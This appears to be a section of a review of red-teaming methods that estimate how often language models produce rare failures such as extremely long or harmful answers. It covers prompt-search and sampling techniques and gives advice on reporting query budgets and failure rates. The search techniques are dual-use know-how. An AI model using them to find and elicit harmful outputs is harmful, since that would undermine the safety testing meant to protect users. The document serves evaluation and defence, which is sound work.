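A search can concentrate on failures without losing their probability if it moves towards them in measured steps. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, did this with queries alone. They wanted to know how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write an answer of 20,000 tokens or more. They sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest answers, which had at least 878 tokens. They then made small random changes to those prompts, accepting a changed prompt only if its answer still passed 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 again. The longest tenth of these had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set at least 8,118. In the last set, about a third reached 20,000. The probability is therefore

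0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.03%.

This took 3,700 queries. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such answer.

The figure applies only to the study's random prompts, which are strings of 40 word fragments that a fixed procedure samples using a small language model. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and Eshra and colleagues say their results do not estimate how common failures are in real use. In four cases they also sampled directly, and the two methods agreed, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. The method also needs a graded measure such as length, because a yes-or-no judge gives the search no intermediate steps.

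Other researchers fix one prompt and estimate how often the model answers it badly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some prompts a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reduce the computation needed by pausing partway through the answers. Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and five of them seem likely to become harmful. The program continues 50 copies drawn from those five and 50 drawn from the other 95. Each copy from the five gets a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001, and each copy from the rest gets 0.95/50 = 0.019, so each group's total weight stays the same. The sum of the weights of the harmful answers is then an unbiased estimate of the probability of a harmful answer.

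The hard part is telling early in an answer whether it will become harmful. In a test with a small story-writing model, where about one answer in 80,000 was toxic, the best version used the model's internal activations early in each answer and a toxicity classifier later, and was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. A version that used the classifier throughout was less than half as efficient as direct sampling. The classifier-only version does not need the activations, but it still needs an interface that lets the tester continue a partial answer.

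Methods that estimate the probability of rare failures are hard to compare on a logarithmic scale, because an estimate of exactly zero has an infinite error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. This setting can change how methods rank. In tests on models with one to four layers, the paper's estimator often did best when both errors counted about equally, but a method that tends to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized much more. The paper's estimator uses internal activations, so a black-box red team could use the score but not the estimator.

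| Work | What it estimates | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The highest elicitation probability among many inputs | Word probabilities, or about 100 answers per input |
| Eshra and colleagues | The share of random prompts with an extreme answer | Outputs only |
| Liu and colleagues | The chance that one prompt gets a harmful answer | Control over partial answers, and internal activations for the best version |
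| Parulekar and Liu | The share of inputs for which one particular word is the most probable next one | Internal activations |

### What a report should state

A reader needs to know how many queries a method used, including any calls left out of its stated budget, to interpret the number of failures it found. The few-shot generator of Perez and colleagues looks query-efficient at 20,000 queries, but not at 1,020,000, the total when the omitted calls are included. A report should list calls to the target for preparation and for testing, calls to the judge and the test writer, and any records or trained models taken from earlier work.

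It should also give the pool's source and size, any filters, and the share of random inputs that failed. It should give the judge's exact version and threshold, and the errors found in a sample that people labelled. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting those errors separately for each target model and test method.

When evaluators sample several answers to each prompt, they need to make clear whether they are counting failures by prompt or by answer. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful answers. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which matters more to users. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm rate with both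 an exact count of failures and an exact number of tests.

The stopping rule alone can change the estimated failure rate. Suppose every test has a 1% chance of failing, and a red team stops at its first failure and estimates the rate as one divided by the number of queries. Over many such runs, the estimate averages 4.7%, because runs that end early produce very high rates. A team that stops when it reaches a goal should report how many goals it reached and how many queries it used on each goal, including the goals it gave up on.

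A report should plot the number of failures found, and the number of different kinds, against the number of queries, because rankings can change with the query budget. Red-Bandit, for example, trailed its strongest rival after one attempt per request but led after ten. If the curve flattens, the search may have used up the failures in the pool or become stuck in one area. A second curve for random testing on the same pool helps to tell these apart, because if random tests are still finding new failures, the pool has not run out.
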